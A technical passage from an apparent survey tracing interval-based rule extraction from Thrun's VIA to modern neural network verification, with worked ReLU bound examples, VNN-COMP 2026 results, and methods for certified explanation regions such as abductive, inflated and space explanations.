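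The paper's method avoids this with a constraint it calls anchoring (not the Anchors method). In practice, a small average error under this constraint was a reliable sign that the explanation also held where it mattered. An average can therefore be informative if the method ties it to the right region. Both studies concern numerical approximations more than if-then rules, but a decision tree fitted in the same way, such as LORE's, has nothing built in to prevent the problem.

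### What a 95% rule leaves open

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if a classifier could be a decision tree of any depth, an anchor with a precision below 1 is "fully uninformative" about it. The theorem assumes real-valued inputs from a distribution that gives every region some probability.

The anchor fixes the class for 95% of its box, but it doesn't identify which 95%. Suppose somebody picks 1,000 points in the box. A deep enough tree can surround each point with its own tiny box and assign that box either class. If the tiny boxes together hold less than 5% of the probability in the anchor's box, the anchor still has the required precision, whichever classes the 1,000 points get.

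The paper proves that anchors become informative, even with a precision below 1, if the tree's depth is limited, because a shallow tree doesn't have enough branches to isolate so many points. Real classifiers aren't chosen to make an explanation fail, so a 95% anchor will usually be more informative than the worst case suggests. But using it for a particular loan applicant assumes that the classifier is reasonably simple near that applicant, and the anchor provides no evidence for this.

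An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is informative for trees of any depth. A finite sample of real-valued inputs cannot establish that precision, so a proof is needed.

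## Proving properties of networks and regions of equal class, 2017–2026

Researchers returned to proofs about whole regions in the late 2010s, mostly to check that networks were safe rather than to describe them in rules. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues had shown that changing an image too slightly for people to notice could change the class a network gave it. Testing more images can't prove that no such change exists. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the changed images form a box around the original, and researchers wanted to know whether the network gives every image in the box the same class, as Thrun had asked about the regions his rules described.

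Another early test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program for proving properties of ReLU networks, and tested it on these networks. A typical property is that a network must, or must not, give certain advice when each of its five inputs is within a given range.

This work became a field called neural network verification, which has had a yearly competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem format that works like VIA's test. Each specification defines a counterexample, and a program proves the property by showing that none exists. The report does not cite Thrun, so the similarity is not evidence of influence.

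### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest method in use, interval bound propagation, does the same calculation as Gallant's forward test. Suppose that m lists the midpoints of a layer's activation intervals and r lists half their widths. The intervals for the next layer's net inputs then have

midpoints W m + θ and half-widths |W| r

where W is the matrix of weights, θ lists the biases, and |W| is W without its minus signs. Bounding a whole region therefore costs about twice as much as running the network once, and graphics processors can bound many regions at the same time.

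The forward calculation alone loses precision everywhere VIA does, and loses more because it has no backward phase. But it is fast enough to run during training, and in 2018 Gowal and colleagues used it there to penalise networks whose intervals allowed a wrong class. This training produces networks that are easier to verify with the forward test.

Such training lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained with a related method. One classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% kept their correct class when each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for another network with the same architecture were 57.2% and 35.5%.

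### Linear programmes over several layers

VIA misses some valid rules because it analyses each weight layer separately and passes on only one interval per unit. A linear programme can cover all layers at once if linear inequalities also describe the transfer functions. Ehlers published a way to do this for ReLU in 2017.

Suppose that a unit's net input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the activation a equals z, and if u is at most 0, a is 0. Both cases are already linear. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is called unstable, and three inequalities replace the ReLU:

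a ≥ 0

a ≥ z

a ≤ u (z − l) / (u − l)

Linear constraints describe the smallest triangle that contains the ReLU's bent line between the lower and upper bounds, l and u, on its net input. They link each activation to its net input, which is a weighted sum of earlier activations, and so preserve relations between units from layer to layer.

The following network, constructed here as an example, has two inputs and four hidden units:

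net_y = 2 − ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1) − ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

The net input equals 2 − |x1| − |x2|. If both inputs lie in [−0.9, 0.9], its smallest value is 0.2, so the rule "the net input is positive" is valid. The forward test finds a lower bound of −1.6. VIA assumes that the four activations add up to at least 2, but since each can reach 0.9, any one of them could still be 0. No interval of an input or hidden unit shrinks, so VIA doesn't accept the rule.

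With the triangle, ReLU(x1) is at most 0.5x1 + 0.45 and ReLU(−x1) is at most −0.5x1 + 0.45. Their sum is at most 0.9 because the x1 terms cancel. The same holds for x2, so the lower bound is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, and one linear programme proves the rule.

The triangle has a loss of its own, because it allows points above the ReLU line. Take a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and

net_y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1

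The true minimum is 0.1, but the linear programme returns −0.15 because, at x = 0, the triangle allows the second activation to be as high as 0.25 when its actual value is 0.

VIA proves this rule by contradiction. If the output is at most 0, the second activation must exceed the first by at least 0.1. The second can't exceed 0.5, so the first is at most 0.4, which requires x to be at most 0.4. The second is also at least 0.1, which requires x to be at least 0.6, and no x can satisfy both conditions. A single linear programme over all layers is therefore not always stronger than repeated sweeps over separate layers.

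The larger programme has a variable for every unit in the network, and solving it requires the bounds l and u for each hidden unit. Computing these bounds by linear programming takes two more programmes per unit. Interval bound propagation avoids the extra programmes, but its looser bounds make the triangles larger.

Most leading verifiers therefore use linear bound propagation instead of solving the full programme. They replace each unstable ReLU with one line above it and one below, then substitute these lines backward until the output's bound depends only on the inputs. They then find the bound's smallest value over a box by adding up the ends of intervals.

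The lower line can be a = αz with any slope α from 0 to 1. Every slope in this range gives a correct bound, but some give much tighter bounds than others. In the one-input example, a slope of 1 gives a lower bound of −0.9, a slope of 0 gives −0.4, and a slope of 0.25 gives −0.15, which matches the bound from the linear programme. The verifier α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent, and this search can't make a proof unsound.

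### Branch and bound

If the bounds aren't tight enough, a program can split the problem and bound each part again, a method called branch and bound. In 2018 Bunel and colleagues showed that several exact verification methods were versions of it. Thrun's general-to-specific search also splits a box until VIA can decide each part, but it can only split the input ranges. Branch and bound can also split on a hidden unit, with one case for a net input of at least 0 and one for at most 0, so that the unit's ReLU is linear in each case.

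One split is enough for the one-input example:

- If x is at most 0, both activations are 0 and the output is 0.1.
- If x is at least 0, the first activation equals x and the second is at most 0.5x, so the output is at least 0.1.

The second unit is still unstable in the second case, but the bound is already good enough. The four methods compare as follows on the two examples:

| Method | 2 − \|x1\| − \|x2\| | ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1 |
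|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | not proved (−1.6) | not proved (−0.4) |
| VIA, without splitting | not proved | proved |
| Triangle, one linear programme | proved (0.2) | not proved (−0.15) |
| Triangle with branch and bound | proved | proved after one split |

For a ReLU network, this process always reaches an answer given enough time, because fixing the case of every unstable unit makes the network linear. That removes VIA's remaining loss, but the number of cases can double with each unstable unit, as expected for a co-NP-hard problem. Sigmoids never become exactly linear, so splitting them only tightens the bounds.

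The number of unstable units depends on how a network computes a function, not only on the function itself. The competition includes a program, ReluSplitter, that rewrites a network to have more unstable units without changing its outputs. This makes properties of the network harder to prove but doesn't change whether they are true.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The 2026 competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Stony Brook University's Vibecheck came a close second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

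The next table gives the most successful program's results on five groups of problems:

| Problems | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small images, short time limit (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
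| Small images, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Generated road images (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

Thrun's robot-arm network had 54 weights and biases. The largest network entered in 2026, the image classifier VGGNet16, had 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty. The road-image networks are large but have only five inputs, so cutting the input space into small boxes is practical. Most of the image problems concern tiny boxes around single pictures, while a useful rule would have to cover a much larger region.

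The selection of problems also affects the success rates. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 problems removed the properties that a simple method could prove. Another group of 60 problems came from networks trained to be easy to verify, and α,β-CROWN left 22 of them undecided.

Results on the ACAS Xu benchmark show what bounds and splitting each contribute to a modern verifier. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program with optimised linear bounds and no splitting, proved 54 of the 139 true properties. Agate, which combined plain interval propagation with input splitting, proved 85. Three programs that combined better bounds with splitting proved all 139 and found all 47 counterexamples, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

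The problems closest to Thrun's rules come from a benchmark called safeNLP. It starts from sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and adds variants of each sentence with the same meaning. Each variant is turned into 30 numbers, which make it a point in space, and the smallest box that contains all the variants of a sentence is the region to check. The verifier has to prove that a network with 128 hidden units gives every point in the box the same class. The benchmark has 1,080 such problems, and the verifier gets 20 seconds for each. A proof covers the whole box, including points that don't correspond to any sentence.

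One entrant, SobolBox, sampled inputs, searched near the most extreme outputs, and declared a property true, without proof, if it found no violation. This worked well on ACAS Xu, where 115 of its "true" verdicts were correct and it received no penalty. On the road-image problems it received two penalties, probably for declaring two false properties true, since the leading programs found 12 counterexamples there and SobolBox found only 10.

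Programs meant to prove their answers can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN and 94 for another verifier, NeuralSAT. One benchmark for catching bugs uses networks built from random logic formulas, much as in Wurm's hardness proof, so the organisers know the correct answers in advance. A longer-term goal is to require each program to output a proof that a separate checker can verify.

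### Approximating a region from inside or outside

A verifier checks a property of a given input region. Some later work instead computes the region from the outputs. The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that lead to them, and its shape is usually too complicated to describe exactly. Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, describe two ways to approximate it with intervals. An inner approximation contains only inputs from the preimage, while an outer approximation contains all of them and perhaps others.

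Only an inner approximation gives valid if-then rules for a class. VIA's backward phase produces an outer approximation, such as the box of possible exceptions that remains when a rule test fails.

In 2023 Kotha and colleagues published a method for computing tighter outer approximations of preimages. It bounds how far the preimage can extend in a chosen direction of the input space, using a linear relaxation of the whole network and the condition on the output. Each bound adds one flat side to an enclosing polyhedron. VIA's backward phase also bounds how far a region extends, but only along the axes and for one weight layer at a time.

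Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska developed a method for inner approximations. Within a box, linear bound propagation gives a linear expression that never exceeds the network's output. Wherever this expression is above the threshold, the output is too, so the class is certain. These points form a region with flat sides. If the region is too small, the method splits the box and repeats the calculation.

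The network 2 − |x1| − |x2| shows the advantage over boxes. Suppose both inputs range from −2 to 2. Splitting each input at 0 makes every ReLU linear within each quarter of the square, so the method finds the exact region there, a triangle. Where both inputs are positive, the triangle is x1 + x2 < 2. The four triangles form a diamond that fills half of the square, and no finite list of boxes could fill that diamond completely.

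### Growing a certified region around an example

Other researchers start from one example, as Thrun did in his specific-to-general search, and look for an abductive explanation, which is a set of features whose values in that example guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take. A program can find one by letting features vary one at a time, much as Craven and Shavlik's 1994 method dropped the conditions of a rule, and using a verifier to check at each step that the class is still guaranteed.

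VeriX is a program that does this for neural networks. In 2024, Izza and colleagues published inflated explanations, which also widen the remaining fixed values into intervals. The result is a box in which every input gets the same class.

Thrun's two-condition rule for the robot arm, "if a2 ≤ 90.5° and a3 ≤ 27.3°, then safe", fits both kinds of explanation. Thrun's program generalized the rule from an example with the second joint at 80° and the third at 20°. Fixing these two values guarantees "safe", which is the condition for an abductive explanation. Widening them to the rule's bounds gives an inflated explanation. The program widened intervals in random order instead of first releasing whole features, but it used the same cycle of widening, testing and undoing.

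The newer methods have a better test because an exact verifier, given enough time, never rejects a valid region. The region therefore stops growing only when the next step would include an exception. As in the 1990s, the result depends on the order in which the program relaxes the features, and a box fits a slanted boundary badly.

### Space explanations

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by letting the region have almost any shape. It defines a space explanation for class C as any logical formula that guarantees C for every input that satisfies the formula, so Thrun's box rules are a special case.

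Their method also begins by assuming the opposite. A solver receives one set of conditions that fixes the inputs to an example of class C and another set that describes the network, the allowed inputs, and a class other than C. These sets contradict each other, and the solver produces a proof of the contradiction. From this proof the method computes a Craig interpolant, a formula with three properties:

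- It follows from the first set.
- It contradicts the second set.
- It uses only variables that occur in both, which here means the inputs.

The interpolant is true of the example because it follows from the first set. It also contradicts the second set, so every input that satisfies it has the same class as the example. It is therefore a valid rule that covers the example and usually many other inputs.

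Craven's five-input network shows how this works if its inputs may take any value from 0 to 1. The output is true when 6x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 4x5 exceeds 9. Take an example with x1 = 0.9, x2 = x3 = 0.8 and x5 = 0.1, for which the sum is 11.4. The assumption of the opposite class says that the sum is at most 9, so the contradiction is that 11.4 is greater than 9. Three possible interpolants are:

| Strength | Rule for "true" |
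|---|---|
| Strong | sum ≥ 11.4 |
| Middle | sum ≥ 10.2 |
| Weak | sum > 9 |

All three are valid. The weak one covers the most inputs and here describes the class exactly. For a network with hidden ReLUs, the solver must check several cases, and the interpolant combines inequalities from all of them.

Labbaf and colleagues compared their method with the box-growing approach on a network for predicting heart attacks, with 13 inputs and 50 hidden units in one layer. They computed explanations for the 303 patients in the data set. Since the published program for inflated explanations handled only decision trees, they wrote their own version for networks, using an existing verifier and limiting how many times it could try to widen an interval. These are averages per patient:

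| Explanation | Features no longer fixed | Inequalities or fixed values | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Intervals grown from the abductive explanation | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
| Space explanation | 100% | 51.0 | 1 | 0.04 |

The interval method still left about three of the 13 features fixed at a single value. A box with a fixed continuous feature has no volume, so many of these regions were probably flat, like the line segment that Thrun's search could produce for the XOR network. The limit on attempts may have contributed.

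The space explanations freed every feature and took less than a tenth of the time, but they did not necessarily cover more. Labbaf and colleagues compared regions by checking whether one contained the other, because measuring volume in 13 dimensions is difficult, and consistently found that neither did. When they started from the interval explanation and enlarged it by interpolation, the new region always contained the old one, but this took 2.53 seconds on average.

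But a rule with 51 inequalities, each of which may involve all 13 features, is much harder to understand than one with nine conditions on single features. Removing every unnecessary inequality left about six but took around eight seconds per patient. On a network for handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, space explanations took about ten seconds each and contained 209 inequalities. Attempts to simplify them ran out of time.

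VeriX makes one verifier call per feature, so its running time rose steeply as Labbaf and colleagues enlarged the images from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, while their own program's running time hardly changed. VeriX scaled better when the number of hidden layers increased, probably because the solver in their program has no special techniques for neural networks.

### Fanoos

In *Fanoos*, Bayani and Mitsch (2020) cite Thrun's 1994 paper among earlier uses of interval and related methods for rule extraction. They don't say that they built on VIA in particular, and the calculation in their program, also called Fanoos, is closer to Gallant's forward test.

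Fanoos answers questions such as "When do you move at low speed?" about a trained controller. It divides the input space into boxes, passes each forward through the network, and keeps the boxes whose output interval overlaps the behaviour asked about. It divides these boxes further, up to a limit that depends on how detailed the answer should be. Then it looks for descriptions such as "the angle of the second pole is high" that together cover the boxes.

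Fanoos keeps every box that might produce the behaviour, so the description it gives is an outer approximation. An input that fits the description may not lead to low speed, but an input outside it certainly won't. This is the reverse of Thrun's guarantee, which applies to the inputs that fit a rule. Fanoos can also answer questions about what the controller "usually" does, using random samples instead of proofs.

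Unlike VIA, Fanoos lets the user ask for a simpler or more detailed answer. Users had no such option with Thrun's list of 10,000 overlapping rules. To give a simpler answer, Fanoos can use larger boxes or merge small boxes that together fill a larger one.

Bayani and Mitsch tested this on a controller that balances a double pendulum and on a polynomial model of computer usage. They used more than 130 automatically generated conversations instead of human users. In the computer-usage model, a request for a simpler answer reduced the number of boxes by a median of 8,678 and made the descriptions shorter. For the pendulum, the median reduction was 16 boxes. The answers changed in the requested direction, but the tests did not measure whether people understood them better.

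### Intervals for networks trained as programs

In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) used intervals to extract logical formulas from networks that learn relations, such as "has a father" in a family tree or "reachable within four steps" in a graph. Each fact in the input is either true or false, but families and graphs can be of any size, so nobody can test such a network on every input. The paper cites the 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle but not Thrun, so here again the method resembles VIA but the citations don't show that it derives from it.

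The extractor pairs each logical condition with a box that contains the network's internal values whenever the condition holds. It passes the intervals forward, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If the final interval lies at or above 0, the condition guarantees that the network outputs "true". Joining all such conditions with "or" gives a formula that matches the network on every input. A separate program then compares this formula with the correct definition, which is supplied in advance.

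In one network for "has a father", the final value lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for a person without a father in the data and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for a person with one. The network is therefore correct for families of any size. The intervals are narrow because each condition fixes the relevant inputs almost completely.

One step inside the same network is much closer to failing. For a person without a father, an internal value lies between 0.0047 and 0.0048, and the network uses only whether that value is at least 0. If it were slightly negative, the final value would be about 1.14 and the answer would be wrong. A calculation with careless rounding therefore could not be trusted here, even though the final interval looks safe.

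Hara and Watanabe trained ten networks for each of 14 relations. They proved the result correct in 74 of 100 attempts on the main relations and 22 of 40 on auxiliary ones. In 18 of the 44 failures, the final network had a counterexample. In the other 26, the interval calculation succeeded, but the program could not compare the resulting formula with the definition.

These networks are far easier to analyse than the ordinary ones Thrun had in mind. Each has at most 12 hidden units in its shared circuit, training removed many of its connections, and part of the later training rewarded clear results on the extractor's intervals. The raw formulas could still be very long, and one had 355,428 characters before simplification reduced it to a short rule.

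Extraction also exposed mistakes that testing had missed. Two networks for counting a vertex's outgoing connections made no errors on any validation or test graph, but the formulas extracted from them contained an extra condition, that at least one vertex in the graph was not red. Hara and Watanabe then built graphs with only red vertices, and both networks gave wrong answers.
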